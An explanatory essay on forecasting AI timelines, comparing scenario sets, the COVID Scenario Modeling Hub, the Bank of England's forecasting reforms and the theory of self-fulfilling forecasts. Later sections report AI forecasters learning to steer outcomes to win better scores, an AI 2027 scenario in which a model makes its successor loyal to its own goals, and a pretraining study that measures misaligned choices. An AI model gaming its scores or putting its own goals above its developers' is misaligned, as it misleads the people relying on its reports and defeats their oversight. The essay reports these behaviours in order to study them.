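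The Centre considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there. It did publish other numbers that readers can compare with real data as it comes in. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The Centre then slows this growth, using a rate of 0.7 for Plateau and 0.9 for Take-off. If each year's multiplier is that fraction of the previous year's, the largest run after three years uses about five times as much computing power in Plateau and 31 times as much in Take-off.

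The set still reflects judgements of likelihood. Staff discarded combinations they considered implausible, and the Centre's main takeaways include that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Staff also left out a future that they didn't consider unlikely, in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse. They thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. This is reasonable for an exercise in preparing for trouble, but a reader of the endings could conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse, which nobody at the Centre predicted.

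Some of the dates in the scenarios have now passed. In Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026 and companies can't raise the money to train ever-larger models. In reality, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and METR's time horizons were doubling in less than four months. Because the Centre dated its events and listed its assumptions, readers can see that Plateau is not happening on schedule. But the Centre never said how likely Plateau was, so the miss isn't evidence for or against its judgement.

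### Planning for contingencies

The OECD's scenarios to 2030 are simpler because they vary only the pace of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on them to give governments a range of futures instead of a date. A single scale is easy to understand and update, but it leaves out who controls the technology, which is most of the difference between the Centre's Big AI and Arms race scenarios. The OECD's set would be enough for an official deciding how quickly to hire AI evaluators, but an official working on competition law would get more from the Centre's.

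Sarma and colleagues recommend using ordinary forecasts in much the same way, to structure scenarios. Their model is defence planning, in which planners work out a response to a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. AGI by 2030 would then be one contingency among several. Some policies, such as building technical expertise in government, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as aggressive safety requirements in the near term, make sense only if it arrives soon, and officials should say so when they adopt them. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any available policy would change that chance.

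They acknowledge that planners who prepare for severe possibilities regardless of likelihood can justify almost any amount of spending. A rough probability sets a limit. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in Take-off. On average it pays for itself if the chance of Take-off is above 5%. A chance of 20% or 40% would justify the safeguard and a chance of 1% would not, so an official needs only a rough estimate, but the Centre's scenarios can't provide one.

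### One set of assumptions, several models

Epidemic modellers had a similar problem in 2020. Nobody could predict how many Americans would be in hospital with COVID-19 in six months without knowing how many would accept a vaccine or whether a new variant would spread. Loo, Howerton and colleagues describe in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* how the COVID-19 hub began in December 2020 as an attempt to coordinate modelling work and make it useful for planning.

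In a typical round, the Hub's coordinators asked public health officials what they needed to know and chose two uncertain factors. They gave each factor two values, which made four scenarios. One factor might be whether regulators authorise vaccines for children, and the other whether a variant spreads slowly or quickly. Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on the four scenarios and projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. Because the teams used the same assumptions, most of the differences between their projections came from the models.

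The Hub combined the teams' projections by averaging their probabilities. Suppose one team is almost certain there will be 10,000 to 12,000 admissions a week, and another is almost certain there will be 20,000 to 22,000. Averaging the probabilities puts half on each range and almost none on the gap between them. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give 15,000 to 17,000, which both teams think is very unlikely. From the fourth round, the Hub also left out the highest and lowest values so that one extreme model couldn't distort the result.

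### Bad models and scenarios that didn't happen

Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked the 14 rounds of projections that the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. A projection can be wrong because its scenario assumed something that didn't happen, or because the model was bad even though the assumption was right. Comparing projections with outcomes alone would not have separated these two causes.

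They first checked the scenarios' assumptions. For example, if a round's scenarios had vaccination coverage reaching 70% or 80%, and the real figure was 76%, the two values bracketed it. The data allowed them to check 19 of the 28 factors, and the assumed values bracketed the real one for 14 of them.

Next, they removed the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unforeseen variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they graded the models only on the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

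Even under these favourable conditions, individual models were badly overconfident. A model's 95% range should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but the typical model's range did so only about 40% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the combined projection. On a standard score that rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses, the combined projection did 39% better for hospital admissions, and 58% better for deaths, than assuming that nothing would change. It did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. Hospitals most need a warning when numbers are about to rise, but the combined projection correctly identified only 24% of increases.

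The separate grades show that different rounds went wrong for different reasons:

| Period | Did the scenarios fit? | How did the projections do? |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, Rounds 6 and 7 | Yes, for how easily Delta spread | Worst of any period |
| Arrival of Omicron, Round 10 | No | The Hub cancelled their release |
| Omicron wave, Rounds 11 and 12 | Yes, for spread and severity | Better than four-week forecasts for cases and admissions |
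| After Omicron, Round 13 | Yes, for how quickly immunity faded | Poor, and the models disagreed widely |

The modellers' assumptions about the variant didn't explain why they missed the size and timing of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the unexpectedly fast loss of vaccine protection and changes in behaviour after a quiet early summer. If the Hub had looked only at the total error, it might have spent time adjusting the wrong assumptions.

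In half of the published rounds, an unforeseen variant made the scenarios obsolete, on average 22 weeks in. From Round 13, the Hub therefore used one of its two scenario factors to represent a possible new variant that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues treat the later rounds as valid throughout, but they lacked the data to check this factor. A broad enough assumption about a new variant is hard to contradict, so these rounds are weaker evidence of good scenario design than the earlier ones.

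The evaluation is also weaker because members of the Hub graded their own work. Picking the best scenarios afterwards gives them an advantage over ordinary forecasters, who must commit to one future. If the models had been sound, the projections from the selected scenarios and weeks should have been the most accurate. They were the most accurate in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that the Hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

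Rounds 14 and 15 of the Hub's work informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. Officials mainly needed to know how a future with the boosters would differ from one without them. A probability that the government would recommend boosters would have been useless to them, because they were the ones making the recommendation. Howerton and colleagues didn't test whether the projections led to better decisions.

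### Why Bernanke wanted to drop the fan charts

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the country's main interest rate, Bank Rate, aiming to keep inflation at 2%. In 1992 the Bank began publishing fan charts, which show a forecast as shaded bands that widen into the future, each with a stated probability. In 2023, after large forecast errors during the pandemic and the inflation that followed, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

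Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's software and models had serious faults but that its forecasting record was not unusually bad. Forecast errors had grown at all seven central banks he compared, and the Bank's were around the middle. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks.

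Bernanke objected to how the Bank chose the probabilities in its fan charts. Staff based the width of the bands on the Bank's errors since 2004. The committee could then widen, narrow or tilt them, and Bernanke found little or no data or quantitative analysis behind these changes. He thought the result gave "a false sense of precision". The committee also adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment without making sure they were consistent with each other, although a shock to one usually affects the others. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed saw little value in the charts as a way of communicating.

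Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses from economists who follow the Bank. One of them, Kate Barker, sat on the committee during the financial crisis. She recalled a decision to widen the bands on the charts because the times were unusually uncertain, and added that it never seemed appropriate to say that members had become less uncertain. The width of the bands therefore partly reflected what members felt comfortable announcing.

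Bernanke recommended dropping the charts and publishing selected scenarios beside the central forecast.

### A forecast that depends on investors' guesses

To make its central forecast for inflation, the Bank of England has to assume a path for interest rates, which it sets itself. It uses the path that market prices imply, so the forecast shows what would happen if the Bank's committee set rates as investors expect.

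Suppose Bank Rate is 4% and investors expect it to fall to 3% within two years. On that assumption, staff forecast inflation of 2.5% in the third year. The target is 2%, so experienced readers take the forecast as a hint that the committee won't cut that far. Investors then revise their expectation to 3.5%, and the published inflation forecast depends on a rate path they no longer expect.

People outside financial markets are more likely to read the Bank of England's forecast as a plain prediction. In November 2022 the Bank projected a long recession. Bernanke attributes this largely to the assumption that interest rates would follow the path investors expected, which was probably higher than the committee itself expected. Three months earlier the Bank had projected high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government wouldn't help households with their energy bills, although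 most people expected it to. The Bank stated these assumptions, but news coverage could easily leave them out.

The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand avoid the mismatch by publishing their own forecasts of the interest rate. Adrian Pagan describes a drawback in Aikman and Barwell's collection. People in Australia, he writes, began to treat the central bank's suggested path as what would happen, and made decisions on that basis. Bernanke discussed publishing such a forecast but left it for later. For the time being, he advised the Bank to give the central forecast less prominence and, whenever the committee doesn't believe the assumptions, to add warnings strong enough to come through in media coverage.

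### Two alternatives and nine opinions

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, and in November 2025 it introduced a new format. In the governor's opening remarks, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2025) described two scenarios alongside the central projection. In one, inflation proves persistent and Bank Rate might have to be higher. In the other, households and businesses remain cautious, inflation falls below target and Bank Rate might have to be lower.

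Each scenario includes an illustrative response by the Bank. Richard Barwell had pointed out that without one, a reader couldn't tell how much of the difference between two inflation paths came from the economy and how much from different interest rates. Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025) notes that the assumptions behind the central projection now represent a majority view on the committee instead of its "best collective judgement".

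The minutes included a paragraph from each of the nine members for the first time, Reuters reported. They had voted 5–4 to keep Bank Rate at 4%. Bailey explained that some members thought something like the persistent-inflation scenario was more likely, while others put more weight on something like the weak-demand one. The consultancy Continuum Economics described the same split between members who favoured higher and lower rates. So the Bank now publishes rough judgments of likelihood, without numbers, from named people who have to vote on the rate. According to MNI's *On Hold, But Rate Outlook Leaning Lower*, one member, Catherine Mann, argued for no change whether inflation came in higher or lower than expected, a position that doesn't require a probability for either scenario.

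There is some evidence that analysts use the new paragraphs. Davis (2025), in *BOE Review*, concluded from them that Bailey was the only member who hadn't seen the vote as clear-cut, and that he would probably support a cut soon if the data came in as expected. But the preview for the same meeting was already called "It's All About Bailey", so the paragraphs mostly confirmed what close observers suspected. The Bank was still publishing members' statements in 2026, when Reuters ran extracts from them after a 7–2 vote to hold rates at 3.75%.

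All of this evidence concerns professionals. Sushil Wadhwani, another contributor to Aikman and Barwell's collection, predicted that only a tiny fraction of the public would notice many of the changes Bernanke suggested. The analysts' reports don't show whether households understand the outlook better or whether investors now make smaller mistakes about interest rates.

### How an extreme scenario becomes the default

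The main objection to publishing scenarios without probabilities is that readers can choose whichever one suits them. An investor could quote the Centre's "Agent economy" scenario, a campaigner could quote its "Loss of control", and a minister who prefers not to act could quote its "A bright winter". Nothing in the set would show that any of them was wrong.

Climate research has a well-known example of a scenario being mistaken for a forecast. Around 2010, researchers developed four standard greenhouse gas pathways to give climate modellers common inputs. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of additional heating it produces by 2100. Its developers meant it to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, and gave it no probability. Many later studies nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected outcome. Researchers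 also had a practical reason to choose it, because stronger warming makes effects easier to detect.

In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that reaching RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. They asked researchers to label the pathway an unlikely worst case, not to abandon it. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, pointing out that it had matched cumulative emissions so far very closely. That is a reason to use it for the next few decades, but it doesn't make the coal boom later in the century more likely.

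The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had warned in 2001 that users would assign their own probabilities to an earlier set of emissions scenarios if the developers didn't supply any. Two of the developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, replied that probabilities for social developments would be spurious, because nobody can rerun history to count how often each one happens. Schneider seems to have been right about the users, judging by what happened to RCP8.5, but Bernanke's findings about the fan charts support the developers' concern about spurious numbers.

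Scenarios also make it harder to hold forecasters accountable. David Aikman pointed out that with fan charts, people could check over many years how often inflation fell inside each band. The Hub's evaluators did the same kind of check and found that typical 95% ranges contained the actual outcome about 40% of the time. It isn't clear how anyone could do this for a choice of scenarios. Charles Goodhart, also writing in Aikman and Barwell's collection, thought that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of possible ones was even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart.

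The case for leaving probabilities out is strongest for detailed stories. As Barwell notes, any specific scenario is very unlikely to come true. The Centre's ten endings were full of dates and incidents, so if it had given them honest probabilities, even the most likely might have been well under 1%, and readers could have dismissed the whole set. It also makes little sense to give readers probabilities for their own choices. A government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty needs to know what would follow from signing, just as the health officials needed to know what would follow from boosters.

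Neither reason applies to the questions behind the stories. The Centre has already defined what counts as automated AI research. It could ask a panel like FRI's how likely AI is to make research three times as fast by the end of 2028, and print the answer beside the scenarios in which this happens. If the evidence is weak, the answer could be a range, such as 20–60%, which would still be useful to the official with the £1 billion safeguard. If nobody will give a range, the authors should at least label each scenario to show whether they included it because they expect it or because it would be dangerous.

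### What a timeline group could copy

The Hub's method would suit AI timelines well. The AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and one or two academic groups could agree on four sets of conditions, such as fast or slow growth in computing power, each with or without government limits on training. Each group would then use its own model to forecast when AI will be able to automate coding under each set of conditions. If they gave 2028, 2031 and 2036 for the same set, readers would know that the groups disagreed about how AI develops, not about whether investors will keep paying for chips.

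Writing down the conditions would also make later grading more informative. A single pace figure, like the one Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated for *AI 2027*, doesn't show whether companies had less computing power than the team assumed or got less out of it than the model predicted. Having less computing power would mean the scenario's conditions weren't met, while getting less out of it would be a fault in the model that the team should fix.

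The dates in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update assume that nothing slows AI down, so they have the same problem as the Bank's conditional forecasts. If the authors expect delays, their headline dates are earlier than the dates they believe, much as the Bank's 2022 forecast showed a longer recession than its committee probably expected. If they followed Bernanke's advice, they would state the assumption in the headline. They could also add the date each author actually expects. The team already publishes separate dates for each person, so with little extra work each author could add a paragraph on which scenario they lean towards and what would change their mind.

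The Hub's speed may be the hardest thing for AI forecasters to copy. The Hub took an average of five weeks from fixing its scenarios to publishing the results, and still had to cancel a round when Omicron arrived. The Centre took about eight months. During that time, strong open models from China, such as DeepSeek's, led it to write a new ending for Take-off, and it had no time to put that ending through structured outside review. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon more than quadruples in eight months. A timeline group could update its conditions and dates every quarter, which is roughly how often the AI Futures Project updates its forecasts, and rewrite the stories only when one of the conditions fails.

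## Calculating how a forecast changes its own outcome

When a group updates its forecast of a milestone's date every quarter, investors, companies and governments can react to each update. If their reactions hasten or delay the milestone, the forecast may turn out wrong because the group published it. Economists showed in 1954 that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for such reactions in advance.

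### When a published forecast stays correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could ever forecast the economy using statistics and economic theory, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a prediction can win votes for the leader or for the underdog. All three concluded that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one possible forecast will still be correct after it is published.

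"Continuously" means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A square graph can show the published forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the outcome it produces up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The response curve starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve doesn't jump, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, at a fixed point.

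Suppose a group publishes p, the chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028. The forecast attracts money and talent, so the true chance after publication is

q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

In this example, which uses invented numbers, publishing a forecast of p makes the event's chance 0.2 + 0.5p. If the group publishes 20%, the chance becomes 30%. If it then revises its forecast to 30%, the chance becomes 35%, and further revisions bring the forecast and the chance closer together. They are equal when p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4, so a group that publishes 40% at the start doesn't need to revise its forecast.

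Now suppose the forecast is a warning that leads people to take precautions:

q(p) = 0.6 − 0.3p

Publishing 60% lowers the chance to 42%, publishing 42% raises it to about 47%, and the revisions settle near 46% (0.6 ÷ 1.3). So even when publishing a forecast makes the event less likely, the forecaster can publish a number that stays accurate, because it already accounts for the precautions people take after reading it.

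### Several correct forecasts, or none

A curve that is steep in places can cross the diagonal more than once. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

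The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. But the 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper prints 65%, the chance rises to 66%, and each honest revision moves the forecast further towards 90%. If it prints 55%, the chance falls to just under 54%, and honest revisions move the forecast down towards 10%.

The newspaper can't use accuracy to choose between 10% and 90%, but the bank's customers would care a great deal which one it published. By picking one, the newspaper in effect decides how safe the bank will be. An AI forecaster on a similar curve would be in the same position, and readers would need to know which fixed point it had chosen and why.

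If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose governments will pause AI development if the published chance of a dangerous milestone is above 50%. The true chance is 20% with a pause and 70% without one. Any forecast of 50% or lower leads to a 70% chance, and any higher forecast leads to a 20% chance, so no forecast is correct.

A forecaster who doesn't know exactly where the governments' threshold lies can average over the possibilities, which smooths out the jump. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, the expected chance falls steadily as the published forecast rises across that range, and a forecast of about 49% equals the chance it produces. The group would have to calculate this figure, because adjusting the forecast by trial and error would move it further away. Publishing 50% gives a chance of 45%,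 publishing 45% gives 57.5%, and publishing 57.5% gives about 26%.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when such revisions settle down. They brought the problem into machine learning, where developers routinely retrain a model when new data stop matching its predictions. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved, and that it can fail to converge if any one of their conditions doesn't hold.

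A bank can retrain its model on the results of thousands of loans. A group forecasting AI timelines can't rerun 2028 to see how the world would have responded to a different forecast, so it has to estimate how the outcome depends on the forecast instead of learning this from data.

### How ordinary grading rewards the wrong number

Forecasting tournaments often grade probabilities by squared error, known as the Brier score. A forecaster who says 30% loses 0.7², or 0.49, if the event happens, and 0.3², or 0.09, if it doesn't. When the forecast can't affect the event, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe.

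That stops being true in the first example above, where the forecast helps to bring the milestone about. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The forecaster who publishes 0% is wrong by 20 percentage points but gets the best score. If p is the published forecast and q is the event's probability once the forecast is out, the loss is (p − q)² for inaccuracy plus q(1 − q) for how unpredictable the event is. Publishing 40% removes all of the inaccuracy but leaves an unpredictability term of 0.24. Publishing 0% adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but lowers the unpredictability term to 0.16, so the total falls to 0.20.

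The distortion is larger on the bank-run curve. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09, so they score equally well even though a run is far more likely in the second case. A newspaper gets the best score by printing 100%, which makes the probability of a run about 95% and has an expected loss of only 0.054. In the self-defeating example, by contrast, the best-scoring forecast is about 47% and the honest one is about 46%, so the forecaster gains almost nothing by misreporting.

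Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best one given the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of any prediction when each one's influence on the outcome is counted. In the first example, 40% is stable and 0% is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning and steering. A forecaster can score well by learning how the world is or by steering it somewhere more predictable, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

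Oesterheld and colleagues studied scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They proved that under every such rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one if the outcome responds to the forecast in certain ways. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

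For human timeline forecasters, this is mostly a theoretical worry. Few of them earn money from a Brier score on AGI, and nobody would ruin their reputation by publishing 0% to improve an expected loss from 0.24 to 0.20. The worry is more serious for AI systems trained to get good scores. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways such a system could learn to steer outcomes even if nobody intended it. For example, a model might learn to seek high scores on historical questions, which no forecast can change, and then detect in use that its forecasts affect the answers.

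### Repairs and what they assume

One solution is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as anyone likes to an honest one, provided the response curve isn't too steep. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no rule can do the same for questions with three or more outcomes, such as a timeline that gives separate probabilities for dozens of years.

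Spreading the influence over many forecasters is more practical. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on the price. In the first example, suppose readers react to the average of ten forecasts, and nine of the forecasters publish 40%. The tenth then gets the best expected score by publishing 39.4% rather than 0%. This is another reason to prefer a panel such as LEAP to a single famous forecaster, though a panel only helps if readers pay attention to its average.

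Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each is scored on their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster who makes the outcome easier to predict makes it easier for everyone, so the advantage cancels out. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true odds, but AI experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The method worked in Hudson's experiments, which used a toy environment.

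The last repair is to ask for a conditional forecast instead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such a forecast can remain correct whatever people do in response. During an epidemic, for example, a forecaster can publish the expected number of cases with social distancing and without it. The forecast may change what the government does, but both numbers still hold if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision and no hidden cause influences both that decision and the number of cases.

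Even then, ordinary grading can reward a lie. Suppose an official must choose between two ways of inspecting AI data centres. Method A has a 50% chance of working and method B has 25%, and the official will pick whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the official chooses A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster rates A at only 20%, the official chooses B, which is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. Nobody then tries A, so the false forecast for it is never tested.

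Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, which requires everyone to agree on how much a good result is worth. The second estimates the forecaster's inaccuracy separately from the unpredictability of the event, so that the forecaster gains nothing by choosing an easier question. This estimate needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, which is feasible for traffic or loan defaults but not for an AI milestone, which can be reached only once.

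### A forecast that assumes no slowdown

AI timeline groups have adopted part of the conditional remedy. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

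The main reason for the revision was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

The update also calls for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Without the condition, the update would be predicting an event while asking people to prevent it, and the forecast could come true only if that request failed. With the condition, a pause would leave the forecast untested instead of refuting it. The condition also removes the need to estimate how many people the forecast will alarm before publishing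 it.

As with the team's August dates, though, someone planning for 2027 still has to allow for a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The overall chance is then

(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 50%

If the update persuades enough people to raise the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the overall chance falls to 45%. To make this calculation, readers need the chance of a slowdown and the update's effect on it, but the update's opening summary contains neither.

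Without a slowdown estimate, other people's forecasts are also hard to compare with the team's, just as its own authors' dates were before August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was a little under 50%. He also points out, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), that timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to limit AI progress. It isn't clear whether his figure already allows for that possibility. In the invented example, one person could say 60% and another 50% while agreeing about everything, because only one of them had included the slowdown.

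The condition also covers only one kind of reaction, a deliberate slowdown. An investor who believes the update may put more money into AI, and a company that believes it may hurry to keep up with Anthropic. Both reactions would raise the 60%, so in the terms of Boeken and colleagues, the condition doesn't carry the forecast's whole effect. The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend would cover the missing part if one of them estimated how more investment would change the timeline.

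Of the two missing numbers, the chance of a slowdown would probably be much more useful. If the update raised that chance from 20% to 22%, the overall chance in the example would fall by only one percentage point. An effect that small would be impossible to detect afterwards, and the authors could reasonably call it negligible. Kokotajlo told Huang in 2025 that he didn't expect to have much influence, and an estimate of the effect would have given readers something to dispute. But anyone can check later whether a slowdown happened, so publishing the 20% would expose the authors to some of the risk of being wrong that the condition removes.

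The rest of the update's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the condition and repeats the problem with the title *AI 2027*. Adding "Unless We Slow Down" would have fixed this and matched the authors' recommendation.

### Conditional questions and hidden causes

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, could provide the missing numbers through its conditional pairs. Users forecast the same event twice, once assuming that a condition is met and once assuming that it isn't. When the condition is settled, Metaculus cancels the version that no longer applies and grades the other. For example, users might forecast the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if the leading companies agree to a pause, and the chance if they don't. A separate question about whether the companies will agree would supply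 the weights for combining the two forecasts.

Prediction markets, where people bet on the answers, have been slower to use conditional questions. Alexander says this is because the market has to refund the bets if the condition isn't met, and because these questions attract fewer customers than sports do. AI forecasters don't have either problem, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

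A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. Alexander's example is a question about whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so the answer could be yes even if their policies would help. The same thing could easily happen with a pause in AI development, as these invented numbers show:

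| | After a serious AI incident | Without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments agree to a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 2% |

A pause halves the risk in both situations. But most pauses happen in the dangerous situation, so a correct conditional forecast would put the risk at 7.5% if governments pause and 4.9% if they don't. An official who read only those two figures would conclude that pausing makes a catastrophe more likely. The danger of the situation is a hidden common cause, because it makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely. The conditional remedy has to rule out such causes, and any policy that governments adopt in an emergency is likely to have one.

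The official could avoid the mistake by asking for separate forecasts with and without an incident. But many other causes are possible, and ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could work through all of them for little more than the cost of running the model. One company already tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

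The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test how well AI handles such questions. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The same set-up could measure a forecast's own influence. Researchers could play on from one position many times, in half of the games showing the players a forecast of who will win, and compare the results. This would give them a real response curve, though for a game with much less at stake.

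### What happens when researchers vary the prediction

The clearest way to measure a prediction's influence on people is to assign predictions at random. King and Mertens give the example of a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers picked about 20% of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had shown these pupils were about to make unusual intellectual progress. Eight months later, those pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. Because the pupils were picked at random, knowledge about them can't explain why the prediction came true.

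This experiment supports the idea that predictions can fulfil themselves, but it doesn't show how large an effect AI forecasters have. King and Mertens cite a later review that warned against overstating the effect of teachers' expectations. A teacher also has far more control over a pupil than most readers of a forecast have over AI progress. The researchers also had to deceive the teachers, which King and Mertens identify as a general difficulty in studying such predictions.

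A survey experiment on AI timelines wouldn't need deception, because real forecasts differ so much. Researchers could show one group the AI Futures Project's dates and another the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI, then ask both whether they would support a pause, retrain for another job or buy AI shares. The two forecasts are for different milestones, which the researchers would have to explain carefully. The answers would show how ordinary readers react, but the response curve for AI probably depends more on a few hundred investors, executives and officials, who are hard to recruit and may not do what they say they would.

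Forecasts also reach AI models, a group of readers that researchers can control completely. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of internet text, including stories and forecasts about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. If models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, writing about misaligned AI could help produce it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios, some of them from *AI 2027*. In one, based on the story's Agent-4, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's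 own.

For about two-thirds of the questions, the team also generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. It added these to the training text of two of the models, making up about 1% of that text. It wrote no documents for the remaining questions, to see whether any effect spread to them.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices on the other questions |
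|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The third row is closest to what people fear from gloomy forecasts, and the effect is modest. Adding billions of words about misaligned AI to the training text raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in the situations the documents described, and not at all in others. After the kind of further training developers use to make models helpful and safe, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding the documents caused a lasting increase.

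The second row is better evidence that existing writing about AI matters, since removing that writing lowered misaligned choices on both sets of questions. But the filter removed around 9% of the main training data, including news, research and science fiction about characters such as HAL 9000, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from forecasts. One scenario would be a tiny part of the removed text, even counting the discussion it provoked.

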